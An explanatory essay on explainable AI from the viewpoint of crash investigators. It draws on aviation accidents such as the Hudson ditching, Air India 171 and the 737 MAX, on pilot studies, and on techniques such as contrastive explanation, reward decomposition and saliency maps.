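# Explainable AI for domain experts without AI training: the case of the crash investigator

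## What does a crash debriefing establish, and what changes when an AI was flying?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of computer science that develops methods meant to help people understand why an AI system produced an output or took an action. Engineers use these methods to find defects in systems they built, but most people who have to deal with an AI system's decisions did not build it. Doctors, air traffic controllers and pilots are domain experts, meaning that they are skilled in the field where the AI operates but have no training in how AI systems work. Crash investigators are also domain experts, and their work is a useful test of XAI because aviation already has an established practice for finding out why a person acted as they did.

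If an airliner crashes short of the runway and the pilot survives, investigators will ask what the pilot saw on the instruments and through the windscreen, and what the pilot believed was wrong. They will also ask what effect the pilot expected from each action, which alternatives the pilot considered, and what the pilot intended by the last action. If an AI system was flying instead, the investigators will have the same questions. They will still know a great deal about aviation and almost nothing about machine learning, and they will need answers about as good as the pilot's would have been.

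The survey *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes Debrief, a system that Johnson proposed and that ran in an artificial pilot in a flight simulator. After each simulated patrol, the artificial pilot had to describe its main decisions, its assessment of the situation and the beliefs behind its actions. Johnson's exercise involved no accident, but a crash investigator would ask much the same questions.

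An AI can be involved in a crash in two ways. It may have controlled the aircraft, in which case no human made the decision that the investigators want explained. Or it may have advised a human pilot, who followed the advice or overrode it. If the pilot can be interviewed, they can explain why the advice seemed sound or unsound, but they may know no more than the investigators about why the system gave it. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, imagine a test pilot who must decide when a human should override the AI in a new aircraft. (AAR stands for after-action review, a structured debriefing that the US Army devised in the 1970s.) They point out that overall accuracy figures do not solve the test pilot's problem, because the pilot is responsible for getting this particular case right.

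Experiments have already produced simulated crashes in which an AI advised the pilot. *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, put 23 volunteer pilots through two simulated take-offs modelled on real mountain accidents. One group could consult a general-purpose language model supplied with aircraft manuals and other aviation material. The other group had a purpose-built assistant that compared the state of the flight with past accident reports and gave warnings unprompted. On the first take-off, the engine was running at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the right decision was to stay on the ground. Every pilot with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of the other group avoided this. On the second, 36% of the language-model group got over the mountains, compared with everyone in the other group. The researchers attribute two of the crashes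 directly to the language model. The sample is small, the researchers built the assistant that performed better, and much of the gap may come from its giving warnings without being asked. The researchers were able to interview some of the pilots after their simulated fatal crashes, which investigators cannot do when a pilot dies in a real one.

### What the pilot's account adds

Crash investigators try to recreate the accident, find what led up to it, and give manufacturers and airlines something to fix, according to University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). When pilots in an earlier era forgot to lower the landing gear, the remedy was a warning system. But a record that the gear stayed up does not show whether the pilot forgot, thought the gear was down, or was busy with a fire, and each of these calls for a different remedy. Investigators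 want the pilot's account because pilots can usually tell them which it was. Pilots talk freely, according to BCS's *What IT can learn from aviation safety*, when the findings cannot serve as the basis for a prosecution.

US Airways Flight 1549 shows how the interview fits with the other evidence. In January 2009 the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, lost thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River. Everyone on board survived. The crash-protected flight recorders held the aircraft's height and speed and what the crew said to each other. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, could tell investigators which airports he had considered and why he had ruled them out. Neither the recordings nor his account could show whether he was right, because that depended on a flight that never took place. So the US accident investigator, the National Transportation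 Safety Board (NTSB), had pilots fly it in a simulator. About half of the immediate returns to LaGuardia succeeded, but these pilots knew what was coming. When the NTSB added 35 seconds for a crew to recognise the emergency and choose a response, the simulated aircraft crashed.

The result depended on those 35 seconds, which cannot be calculated from aerodynamics. They allow for the time people take to notice, discuss and decide, and the evidence for that comes from the crew themselves or from recordings of them. The investigators concluded that the aircraft could not have got back in the time available.

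Nobody from the cockpit of Air India Flight 171 can be interviewed. The Boeing 787 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. One passenger survived and all 12 crew members died, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published preliminary findings a month later. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the bureau found that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" within seconds of take-off. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing it. The bureau did not identify which pilot asked the question or establish why the switches moved.

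That is the first thing investigators would have asked a surviving pilot. No pilot survived, so they have had to rely on other evidence. By July 2026 the AAIB had transcribed the cockpit recording and carried out a "psychological autopsy", an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and people who knew them. The Indian government also told the Supreme Court that four simulation tests had taken place, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026).

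The Federation of Indian Pilots, which suspects an electrical fault, commissioned ten simulator exercises. *Pilots' body raises questions, seeks simulator tests in AI-171 crash probe* (Rai, 2026) reports the federation's main claim (the "AI" in the flight number is the airline's code). In the exercises, the aircraft's emergency turbine, which restores essential power after a double engine failure, took about 18 seconds to deploy and rebuild hydraulic pressure. According to the preliminary report, the turbine was operating about four seconds after the switches moved. The federation represents pilots and ran the tests to support its case, so its figure needs an independent check. Its president, C. Randhawa, asks for one and cites the Hudson investigation as the model. He argues that, with the pilots dead, only "technical reconstruction that can be independently replicated" will do. A simulator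 can show how long the turbine takes to deploy, but if a person moved the switches, it can't show what that person intended.

The government had promised a draft report for the first week of October, and on 18 November 2026 it told the court that the investigation was in its last stage. According to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026), the final report had still not been published at the start of December and had no publication date. Meanwhile, the federation was pressing the bureau to examine an electrical fire on the same aircraft in January 2022, though it did not claim that the fire had caused the crash.

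When the recorders are missing too, investigators have very little to work with. A helicopter crashed in the Indian state of Uttarakhand on 30 October 2026, killing the pilot and five passengers. Regulations did not require recorders on that type of helicopter, and it carried none. The New Indian Express' *Uttarakhand helicopter crash* (2026) reports that the AAIB had to piece together the last minutes from the accounts of two other pilots on the same route. Nearly a month later, the AAIB had not established a cause, though a cockpit camera might still help.

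### Written rules and trained models

Aircraft have flown themselves for long stretches for decades, and investigators have managed to investigate their crashes. They have mostly dealt with programmed automation, in which engineers specify what the machine will do. The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 was of this kind, although people often call it AI. The presenter of Oregon State University's podcast *AI, explain yourself* lists malfunctioning AI among the causes of both crashes. His guest, the computer scientist Alan Fern, speaks only of "a little bit of AI". An opinion article in The Hindu said the onboard computer in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, which killed 157 people, had "refused to obey" a pilot who was trying to raise the nose.

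The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was applying a rule, not refusing anything. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, it pushed the nose down. On both flights the sensor reading was false. The rule is short enough that people who have never written code can say what is wrong with it. It relied on one sensor at a time although the aircraft carried two, and it could push the nose down again after the pilots had pulled it up. Fern's own complaint is that the software did not account for how hard the pilots were pulling.

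A trained model provides no such sentence. The usual teaching example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, and Technology's Legal Edge's *Isn't the whole point of a black box to tell you exactly* (2019) describes how one is built. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and passes these numbers through two intermediate ("hidden") layers of, say, 128 units each. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight and adds up the results. The network then produces ten values, one for each digit, and the highest is its answer. Nobody chooses the weights. They start out random, and a training procedure runs through thousands of labelled examples, adjusting all the weights a little each time in the direction that would have reduced the error. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the usual size, there are about 118,000 weights. The networks of interest to aviation can have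 more than a billion, according to *Alexa, land the plane!* from the German aviation research centre ZAL.

Anyone with access can print out these weights, which together cause the output. But they do not give reasons, if a reason is something a person can state, check and dispute, such as that the runway was too short or the sensor unreliable. Miller (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence*, notes that the quantities a network computes in its hidden layers have no labels that a human could interpret. He writes that the experts who build these models understand the algorithm but often cannot tell why it produced a particular decision. People struggle to hold more than five to seven variables in mind when they look for a reason, and a model may combine millions. Such a system is commonly called a "black box", but in aviation that phrase means a flight recorder, so "opaque model" is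 the safer term.

A model's decisions need explaining even when its record is good, because a model can be right for a bad reason. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* describes a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Fuxin Li, a computer scientist at the university, examined it with an explanation algorithm and found that it was relying partly on a large letter R, which marks the right-hand side of the image. Khanna and colleagues borrow software engineering's distinction between a failure, which is a visibly bad decision, and a fault, which is the erroneous reasoning that causes it. The X-ray network had a fault whether or not it had yet failed. Crash investigators start with a failure and have to find the fault that caused it.

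Written rules don't guarantee understanding either. Miller recounts that early expert systems were good at diagnosis, but medical specialists rejected them because they could not understand the systems' decisions. So the difference between MCAS and a trained model is partly one of size, though investigators can at least read written rules and argue over them.

### What would count as an explanation

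Miller admits that there is no agreed definition of explainability. His working definition is that a decision is explainable if someone can understand why it was made and how to change the inputs to get a different answer. That suits investigators, who want to know what produced a decision and what would have prevented it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) also requires that people can act on an explanation, and cites a growing number of studies in which doctors and teachers could not. A list of 118,000 weights does not meet this requirement, but "the pilot forgot the landing gear" does, since it led to the warning system.

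A good explanation should improve a person's mental model, the picture of how a system behaves that the person uses to predict what it will do. Mental models can be wrong and hard to correct. Khanna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations cleared up some misconceptions but left the overall structure of people's mental models largely unchanged. Asking people whether they feel they understand is therefore a weak test. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) find it more promising to have people predict what the AI will decide and interview them afterwards.

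An explanation can also be clear and seem useful, yet be false. It is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output, however plausible it sounds. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the example of a person who has just recognised a cat. Asked how, the person will mention pointy ears and a tail, but putting together that answer is a different task from recognising the cat. According to the article, developers could likewise choose an AI's explanations for their plausibility, and the temptation will be strongest where legal liability is at stake. Pilots rationalise too, so investigators check what a pilot remembers against the recorders. They would have at least as much cause to check a language model's fluent account of its own reasons.

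Explainable AI owes much of its prominence to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, whose Explainable AI programme, managed by David Gunning, funded university teams from 2017. Fern led one of them, with a four-year grant of $7.1 million, and sought algorithms that would let people understand, trust and manage AI systems. Clancey (2019) recalled in a conference talk that the builders of MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, had already used its explanation facility every day to refine its model of disease. MYCIN could answer "why?" by displaying the written rule it had applied, but DARPA's teams had to explain neural networks, which contain no such rules. Clancey asked whether people would find the results of the new methods understandable and useful.

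### Where the comparison with a pilot breaks down

Investigators ask what a pilot saw, expected and intended, and some of these questions apply to an AI better than others. The AI "saw" the data that reached it, which a good recording can establish more exactly than a pilot's memory could. It "expected" something only if it computes predictions, as the game-playing agents that Fern's team studied do. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in pursuit of an objective.) The team's display shows the actions an agent evaluated, the outcome it predicted for each, and what then happened. A viewer who knows the game can spot errors such as predictions that damaged bases will sometimes be repaired, which the rules do not allow. A network that turns sensor readings directly into control movements may contain no prediction to inspect. Intention is even harder to establish, because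 engineers set the objective that training rewarded, but the system may not have been pursuing that objective at the moment of the crash.

An AI would be much easier to investigate than a pilot in one respect, because investigators can copy it and run it again. The NTSB's simulator pilots knew about the geese, but a fresh copy of the AI would have no memory of the accident. Investigators could take it through the same minute repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. The copy also doesn't have to survive the impact, so evidence of an AI's part in a crash like Air India's need not be lost with the aircraft. Johnson's Debrief system worked similarly. It recalled the circumstances of a decision, replayed the decision in variants of the original situation, and treated a factor as critical if removing it changed the outcome. Its explanations left out the agent's individual rules, and it didn't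 need a complete trace of them.

Air traffic researchers propose something similar for AI controllers. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns a "digital twin" of UK airspace, a simulation detailed enough for testing AI agents, with logs that experts can review afterwards. In one sample explanation, an agent tells aircraft A to turn right because A would otherwise have come too close to aircraft B. If B had been ten flight levels (about 1,000 feet) higher, the agent would have given no instruction.

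To rerun the model, investigators need the right version of it and the inputs it received, which they will have only if somebody recorded them. Some systems also choose partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs. Even after a perfect rerun, somebody still has to describe the pattern of behaviour in words.

A pilot can explain a decision in terms the investigator already knows. "I thought we were stalling" uses a concept that the investigator learned in the same kind of training, and it suggests follow-up questions. An AI's decisions may not fit such concepts at all. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) offers limited evidence of this, from two agents with three 30-minute runs each. Human assessors judged the agents by the procedure of a controllers' training college, and a separate assessor moderated the results.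 Hawk, which followed rules drawn partly from expert controllers, scored higher on controlling technique because the assessors could recognise what it was doing. Falcon searched for highly optimised paths, and its solutions looked less like anything the college teaches. Hawk's familiar style did not make it safe, however, as both agents drew criticism on safety, which remained the most important area for improvement.

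The digital-twin researchers suggest partly making up for the missing vocabulary by pointing at things both sides can identify. Their display can circle the aircraft that informed an agent's decision, and controllers can then judge whether they would have been watching the same ones. Even this takes work for each new agent, because what it means for an aircraft to have "informed" the decision depends on how that agent decides.

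## What do domain experts lack when they assess an AI, and what do they need explained?

An air traffic controller can see at a glance that two aircraft are getting too close, but may not know that a trained model can handle familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The controller probably also doesn't know what traffic the developers used to train the particular model in use. These examples involve three kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the work. General AI knowledge covers how people build trained models and how such models tend to fail. System knowledge covers one product: its training data, the objective that training rewarded, and the limits its developers found in testing.

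In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) separate knowledge of the domain from knowledge of machine learning and data, and compare people by how much of each they have. Knowledge of the particular system should be a third category, because even a professor of machine learning lacks it when seeing an aircraft's software for the first time, though the professor would at least know what to ask for.

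The developers of a flying AI have general AI knowledge and most of the available system knowledge. Gilpin and colleagues say engineers also understand the domain, but this may be less true in aviation, where a developer may never have landed in a crosswind. Crash investigators have deep domain knowledge but very little general AI knowledge or system knowledge. Regulators and auditors know how data and algorithms interact and how to compare a system's performance across many cases, but they depend on the developer for much of their system knowledge. A passenger may have none of these three kinds of knowledge, only a general sense of how the world works.

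These people also want explanations for different purposes. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs so they can improve it. The passenger needs to know that the car was trying to avoid killing someone. A court wants to know which rules led to the damage so it can decide who is responsible. The example doesn't include accident investigators, who would need most of the developer's answer, because the remedy depends on it, but in terms that a pilot could follow.

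A person's job title is only a rough guide to what they need explained. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had worked in more than one role. Some had to understand a system well enough to explain it to somebody else, as investigators must when they write their report. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Yet only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. People who use a system every day can often rely on its past performance, but crash investigators have to explain one particular failure.

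### Reasons in professional terms

Domain experts mostly ask for reasons in the terms of their profession, because they can check and act on those. A pilot who learns that the system rejected an airport for its short runway can look up the runway's length. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of a system that warns of possible heart failure. The doctor will want to know the relevant factors in order of concern, how the patient compares with others, and how the prognosis would change if some of the factors did, none of which has to be explained in terms of a neural network.

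Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) reached a similar conclusion about air traffic controllers, medical staff, and the crews and operators of space systems. For *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, they started with 521 publications and reviewed 48 in detail. They found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while these experts mainly need its results and behaviour explained in their professional context. Medical staff, for example, want to know which patient groups a result applies to and whether other experts consider it valid. Controllers should get explanations when their workload is low. The team did not question any controllers, doctors or space operators for the review, and they write that each field still has to validate the requirements.

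One study in their review, of a conversational system for criminal investigators, is closer to the case of a crash investigation. The investigators wanted a clear understanding of the data, the system's processes and its constraints. This is more knowledge of the system than most domain experts are likely to want, according to the review. People whose job is to establish what happened may need to know more about how a system works than people who use it to get their work done, though one study is weak evidence for this.

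DLR has also tested explanations on airline pilots. Its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System recommends alternative airports in an emergency. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes how the developers first gave pilots a simple mock-up, with a hidden human producing the "AI" results, and had them think aloud while using it. The developers then built a working version into an Airbus A321 simulator, where seven airline pilots used it in five emergencies, then answered questionnaires and gave interviews. The interface shows selected information from the system's calculations, which pilots combine with what they already know to work out why it recommended an airport, without needing to understand the algorithm.

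The pilots generally said they could follow the information, but they asked for wording closer to their own terminology. They also wanted to know what "Plan B" they would still have on arrival and how much fuel would be left. With seven pilots and no comparison group, the study could show where the display confused people but could not establish that they had understood the system correctly. A pilot may also think of an excellent reason for the system's choice of airport, even though the system did not use that reason in its calculation. Such an explanation is plausible but not faithful. That may not matter in an emergency if the airport is a good one, but it would mislead investigators.

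For some pilots, explanations are secondary. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot for about an hour and a half each. The four averaged 9,230 flying hours. They worried much more about AI becoming a burden when a situation exceeded its abilities than about whether it could explain itself, but they did want reasons when a recommendation differed from their own view. One wanted to know why the system says "do this like that and not like that".

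### What "why" usually means

The pilot's phrase fits a claim that the computer scientist Tim Miller draws from philosophy and psychology. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. He calls the event that occurred the fact, and the one the questioner expected the foil. The right answer depends on the foil, which often goes unstated. In his example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but a bad one if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

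An investigator who doesn't state the foil may likewise get a true answer to a different question. Suppose an AI was flying the airliner that crashed short of the runway, and the investigator asks why it continued the approach. "Because fuel was low" may explain why it didn't divert to another airport, but not why it didn't climb away and try again, or why it came down short.

Stating the foil also makes the answer shorter. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders in photographs. Pointing out that an animal has six legs is enough to explain why the program labelled it a beetle rather than a spider. A full explanation of the label would also have to cover the eyes, wings and sting.

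Some philosophers reject the idea that every "why" question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, argue that people sometimes ask about a fact out of curiosity, without comparing it to anything, and that the answer must then trace an unbroken chain of causes. Crash investigators have a practical reason to ask such questions, because a remedy may be possible at any link in the chain. They can use a short contrastive answer to decide where to look, but their report has to cover the rest of the chain. Miller's survey concentrates on everyday explanation, where people are usually content with one or two causes.

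Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish contrasts between objects and between times, and both are useful after a crash. Investigators could ask why this aircraft descended too early while another with the same software landed safely, or why the system held the correct path for ten minutes and then left it. The comparison works best when the two cases have nearly the same history, so that the difference stands out. Investigators will learn more from a flight on the same approach in similar weather than from one on another continent.

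People ask other questions besides "why", and Miller orders them all by the reasoning they require. "What" questions are about the facts, including events that nobody observed directly. Answering "how" and "what if" questions requires changing the situation and seeing whether the event still happens. "Why" questions are the hardest, because answering them requires mentally undoing what happened and working through the alternatives. The table applies five common questions to the imagined crash, assuming that the aircraft had two height sensors and one was reading too high.

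| Question | What an investigator would ask | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| What? | What height did the system calculate in the last minute, and what commands did it send? | A record of inputs and outputs |
| Why? | Why did it continue down rather than climb away? | The factors that favoured descending over climbing |
| Why not? | Why did it not hand control to the crew when the sensors disagreed? | The conditions for a handover, and whether the flight met them |
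| What if? | Would it have climbed away if both sensors had been correct? | A rerun with one input changed |
| How certain? | How confident was it in its height estimate, and how often is it right at that level of confidence? | A confidence figure and a track record |

An investigator needs to know how confident an AI is in a result and how reliable its confidence figures are. A figure of 95% is of little use to an investigator unless the system has been right about 95% of the time when it gave that figure. Theis and colleagues report that error margins and confidence intervals help people accept an AI's results, but also that most people struggle with uncertain information. One pilot whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said you can talk to a young co-pilot to set expectations, and asked of an AI, "How does it tell how good it is?"

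Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, collected questions that passengers might ask after a crash. They showed 17 licensed drivers six half-minute videos, supposedly from an autonomous car. Two showed ordinary driving, two a near-crash and two a crash. After each video, participants could question the car through a chat window, where a researcher secretly typed the answers. They asked more than 300 questions. Many were about the car's state and what it was doing. Participants also challenged its decisions and asked what such cars can do in general. The footage came from human drivers, so the study can't show how an autonomous car fails, but it does show that people's questions go far beyond "why". According to the researchers, existing tools don't readily answer many of these questions because AI specialists chose in advance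 which ones the tools would address.

### How expertise helps and misleads

An expert can find a fault without knowing any machine learning if an explanation shows something that makes no sense in the domain. Gilpin and colleagues describe a case much like that of the chest X-ray network that relied on a letter R. A saliency map, which shows the parts of an image to which a model's output was most sensitive, highlighted the hospital's name on a cancer scan. A doctor would see that something was wrong but might think the explanation was faulty, when it had correctly revealed a fault in the model.

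Pilots already work by looking for what doesn't fit. One told Zhang and colleagues that he doesn't interpret every number on his instruments. If the hydraulic pressure is in the green range, he doesn't care whether it is 260 or 280 bar. Pilots also know what response to expect from each step of a checklist, so they notice when it doesn't happen. These habits would help them spot an AI's odd behaviour if they had seen enough of its normal behaviour to compare it with.

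The same habits can mislead them. In the DLR simulator, small red and green arrows showed how much weight the system gave each factor, but some pilots thought they predicted whether the factor would rise or fall. Würfel and Flemisch report that some also read red as "out of limits", a natural reading for a pilot used to instruments with a green range, when the system had only rated a value as bad. Causal explanations carry a similar risk. Theis and colleagues cite research in which such explanations helped people in unfamiliar situations but could make people with experience of a subject less confident and less accurate.

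Experts may also read human motives into the system. All four pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues spoke of AI as a single being, much like a co-pilot, and one said that it "somehow must fear for own life". Fear of dying is a reason to expect some care from a human co-pilot, but not from a trained model. De Graaf and Malle, cited by Miller, argue that because people give artificial agents human traits, they will expect explanations of them in the same terms as explanations of human behaviour.

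The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two senses of "why", a distinction Miller also discusses. "Why are ball bearings spherical?" is a question about purpose, and the answer is that a designer wanted them to roll. "Why are planets spherical?" can only be a question about how they came to be that way. When investigators ask why a pilot descended, they are asking about the pilot's purpose. If they ask about an AI's descent in the same sense, they assume the descent had a purpose, when the only explanation may be how training and a false sensor reading produced it.

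### Does knowing about AI help?

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) bears on whether general AI knowledge protects people from such mistakes. It compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. Each robot succeeded in one video and failed in another. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers.

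The numbers were the robot's Q-values, which are learned estimates of how good each available action is. The robot takes the action with the highest value. But the researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to, so nobody could have used them to work out why the robot moved as it did.

The AI students and the people without an AI background both tended to rank the robot that gave reasons highest, but they differed over the other two. The AI students had about twice the odds of giving the robot with the numbers a higher ranking. They ranked it as less understandable than the robot that announced its moves, but more intelligent. People without an AI background showed no clear preference on intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups trusted numbers more than was warranted, for different reasons, and that the AI students were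 more inclined to do so.

The success of the robot that gave reasons is not reassuring either. Q-values determined its moves, but a translation model generated its reasons, which were meant to sound like those a person might give while making the same moves. Participants judged how the explanations came across, and the study did not test whether they could predict a robot's behaviour or find a fault in it. None of them were selected as domain experts, and the AI students were not professional developers.

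### Three remedies and their weaknesses

Researchers disagree about how to close the gap between the expert and the system. DLR fits the explanation to the expert, so pilots and doctors can use the result without first studying AI. Gilpin and colleagues also want explanations to suit their audience, but they warn against judging them by whether the audience is satisfied. They cite Langer's 1978 finding that people will accept empty information if it has the form of an explanation. Developers who adjust an explanation until experts like it may therefore lead those experts to trust a system they shouldn't.

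For an investigator, the more serious objection is that somebody has to decide in advance what the expert will find relevant. An explanation that always makes professional sense can hide the kind of fault that experts are good at spotting. If the designers of the cancer system had limited its explanations to medical findings, no doctor would have learned that it was relying on the hospital's name.

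The second remedy is to teach experts about AI. For her doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) observed and interviewed expert scientists and AI developers in an ethnographically informed study. She concludes that experts who start to use a new system need support, adequate training, and continuing contact with the system's developers. These should come before explanations, which are of little use to people who cannot yet work the software. Her literature reviews also point to a widening gap between newcomers who know about AI but have little experience of the domain, and veterans who know the domain but less about AI. An investigation agency that filled its AI posts with newcomers could lose the domain judgement it most needs.

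The results from the AI students are the strongest evidence against relying on training. The students had already taken exams on the relevant kind of learning algorithm, yet they still gave too much credit to numbers they had no way to interpret. They lacked knowledge of the particular system, which a general course cannot provide. However, Ehsan and colleagues compared two existing groups and did not test training itself, so a course for investigators focused on how AI systems fail might have a different effect.

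The third remedy, pairing experts with developers, is the only one that gives experts direct access to people who know the system. Simkute argues that explainability should grow out of continuing collaboration between the two. The professionals interviewed by Hoffman and colleagues also said they needed access to trusted engineers and vendors. After a crash, though, the developer may be partly responsible, and investigators may be unable to tell whether its answers leave out inconvenient facts. Miller notes that the person explaining may have different goals from the person asking and may want to persuade more than to inform.

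Investigators will still have to question the developer, because nobody else knows as much about the system. Some general AI knowledge would make investigators harder to mislead. They would know to ask what situations the training data left out and how the system had performed in them, and to insist on seeing the test results. They could also learn from developers how a system works before any accident, when the developers have less reason to be defensive.

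## What kinds of explanation can an AI system give, and what does each one show?

Investigators who have the right version of a model and the inputs it received can get several kinds of explanation from it. Many are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. Others show numbers that the system itself used to make the decision. A hypothetical landing makes them easier to compare.

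In this invented example, an AI agent is landing an airliner. The flight is 50 minutes late, there is a tailwind, and the runway has standing water on it. Just before touchdown, the agent can continue or go around, which means climbing away and trying again. It continues, and the aircraft runs off the far end of the runway.

### Reward decomposition

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns which actions tend to earn more. Many such agents, including the robots in Ehsan and colleagues' study, choose actions by their Q-values. Q(s,a) is the expected future reward from taking action a in situation s. If continuing an approach had a Q-value of 12 and going around had 0, investigators would know that the agent rated continuing higher, but not why.

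Reward decomposition splits the score into named parts. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, set out the method for an agent that plays a strategy game. Before training, the developers sort the rewards into types. The agent then learns a separate estimate, Q_c(s,a), for each type c, and the overall value is the sum of these estimates:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a), summed over all reward types c

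The agent chooses by this total, so the parts are the actual numbers behind its choice. For the invented landing they might be:

| Reward type | Continue | Go around | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Fuel | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Overrun risk | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Continuing scored 12 points more than going around. Punctuality added 15 points to that difference, fuel added 2 because going around burns more of it, and overrun risk took away 5. Without punctuality, continuing would have scored −8 and going around −5, so the agent would have gone around. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a comparison like the last column a reward difference explanation. It also lists a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation, which gives the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. In this case, it would list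 only punctuality.

Investigators could conclude that the agent's estimates included a higher risk of overrunning if it continued, and that punctuality outweighed this risk, but not that −6 was a sensible figure. Suppose the developers had set a penalty of 1,000 points for an overrun. A score of −6 would then correspond to a chance of about 0.6%, or one overrun in every 170 landings. If that was about right for a wet runway with a tailwind, the fault lay in the rewards, which allowed punctuality to justify a risk that no airline would accept. If the real chance was nearer one in five, the agent had badly underestimated the danger and probably needed more training on wet runways. An aviation expert can help decide which explanation is right, but only if they know the developers' penalty figure.

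The parts can also expose a fault in an agent that behaves well. Anderson and colleagues trained a game-playing agent that appeared never to attack friendly units unless it had no other option. Yet its estimates for attacks on enemies often included a large penalty for damaging friendly units. The researchers traced this to the training method, in which the agent learned from its own play while still making random exploratory moves.

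The main limitation of reward decomposition is that developers have to build it in before training. If an agent learned only a single total, investigators cannot recover the parts from it after a crash. Each part also comes from a neural network, so the table doesn't show why the overrun estimate is −6.

### Saliency maps

To find out which parts of the input mattered, investigators can change them one at a time and watch the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with agents that play video games from the screen image. Their method blurs a small patch of the image, feeds the altered image to the network, and compares the network's scores for the available actions with the original scores. The saliency of the patch is half the squared distance between the two sets of scores:

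S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original input, I′ is the same input with the patch blurred, and π stands for the scores. The researchers repeated this every five pixels and coloured the image according to the results. They blurred each patch instead of covering it with a grey square because a square adds new edges and colour, which might make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant.

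Suppose a saliency map of the invented landing is bright over the runway markings and dark over the standing water. Investigators can infer that blurring the water hardly changed the agent's scores, which is a useful lead because a pilot would have been watching the water. But they can't infer that the agent had no information about the water, because that information might also have come from a weather report or earlier images.

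Greydanus and colleagues found an example of this in the game Pong. Their agent often won with a shot its opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map showed that it depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, not even the ball. The ball and the opponent moved completely predictably, so the agent had little need to check the latest image. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent had learned to beat one particular opponent and would do poorly against another.

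A bright patch is also ambiguous because squaring the distance removes the sign, so investigators can't tell whether the runway markings favoured continuing or going around. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two maps that look essentially the same, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". A map of this kind can show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them.

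Agents that use Q-values bring another complication. Each output reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action would be in it, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. An engine fire might lower the scores for continuing and going around equally, so it would be very bright on the map without having affected the choice. Investigators could avoid this by measuring how much each patch changes the difference between the two scores.

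Investigators could also combine saliency with reward decomposition, as Anderson and colleagues did. Anderson's team altered whole objects rather than patches of pixels, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and made a separate map for each part of the score. In the landing case, investigators could edit the water out of the image and look only at the overrun estimate. If it stayed at −6, the water in the image had played no part in it, which would greatly narrow the search for the fault.

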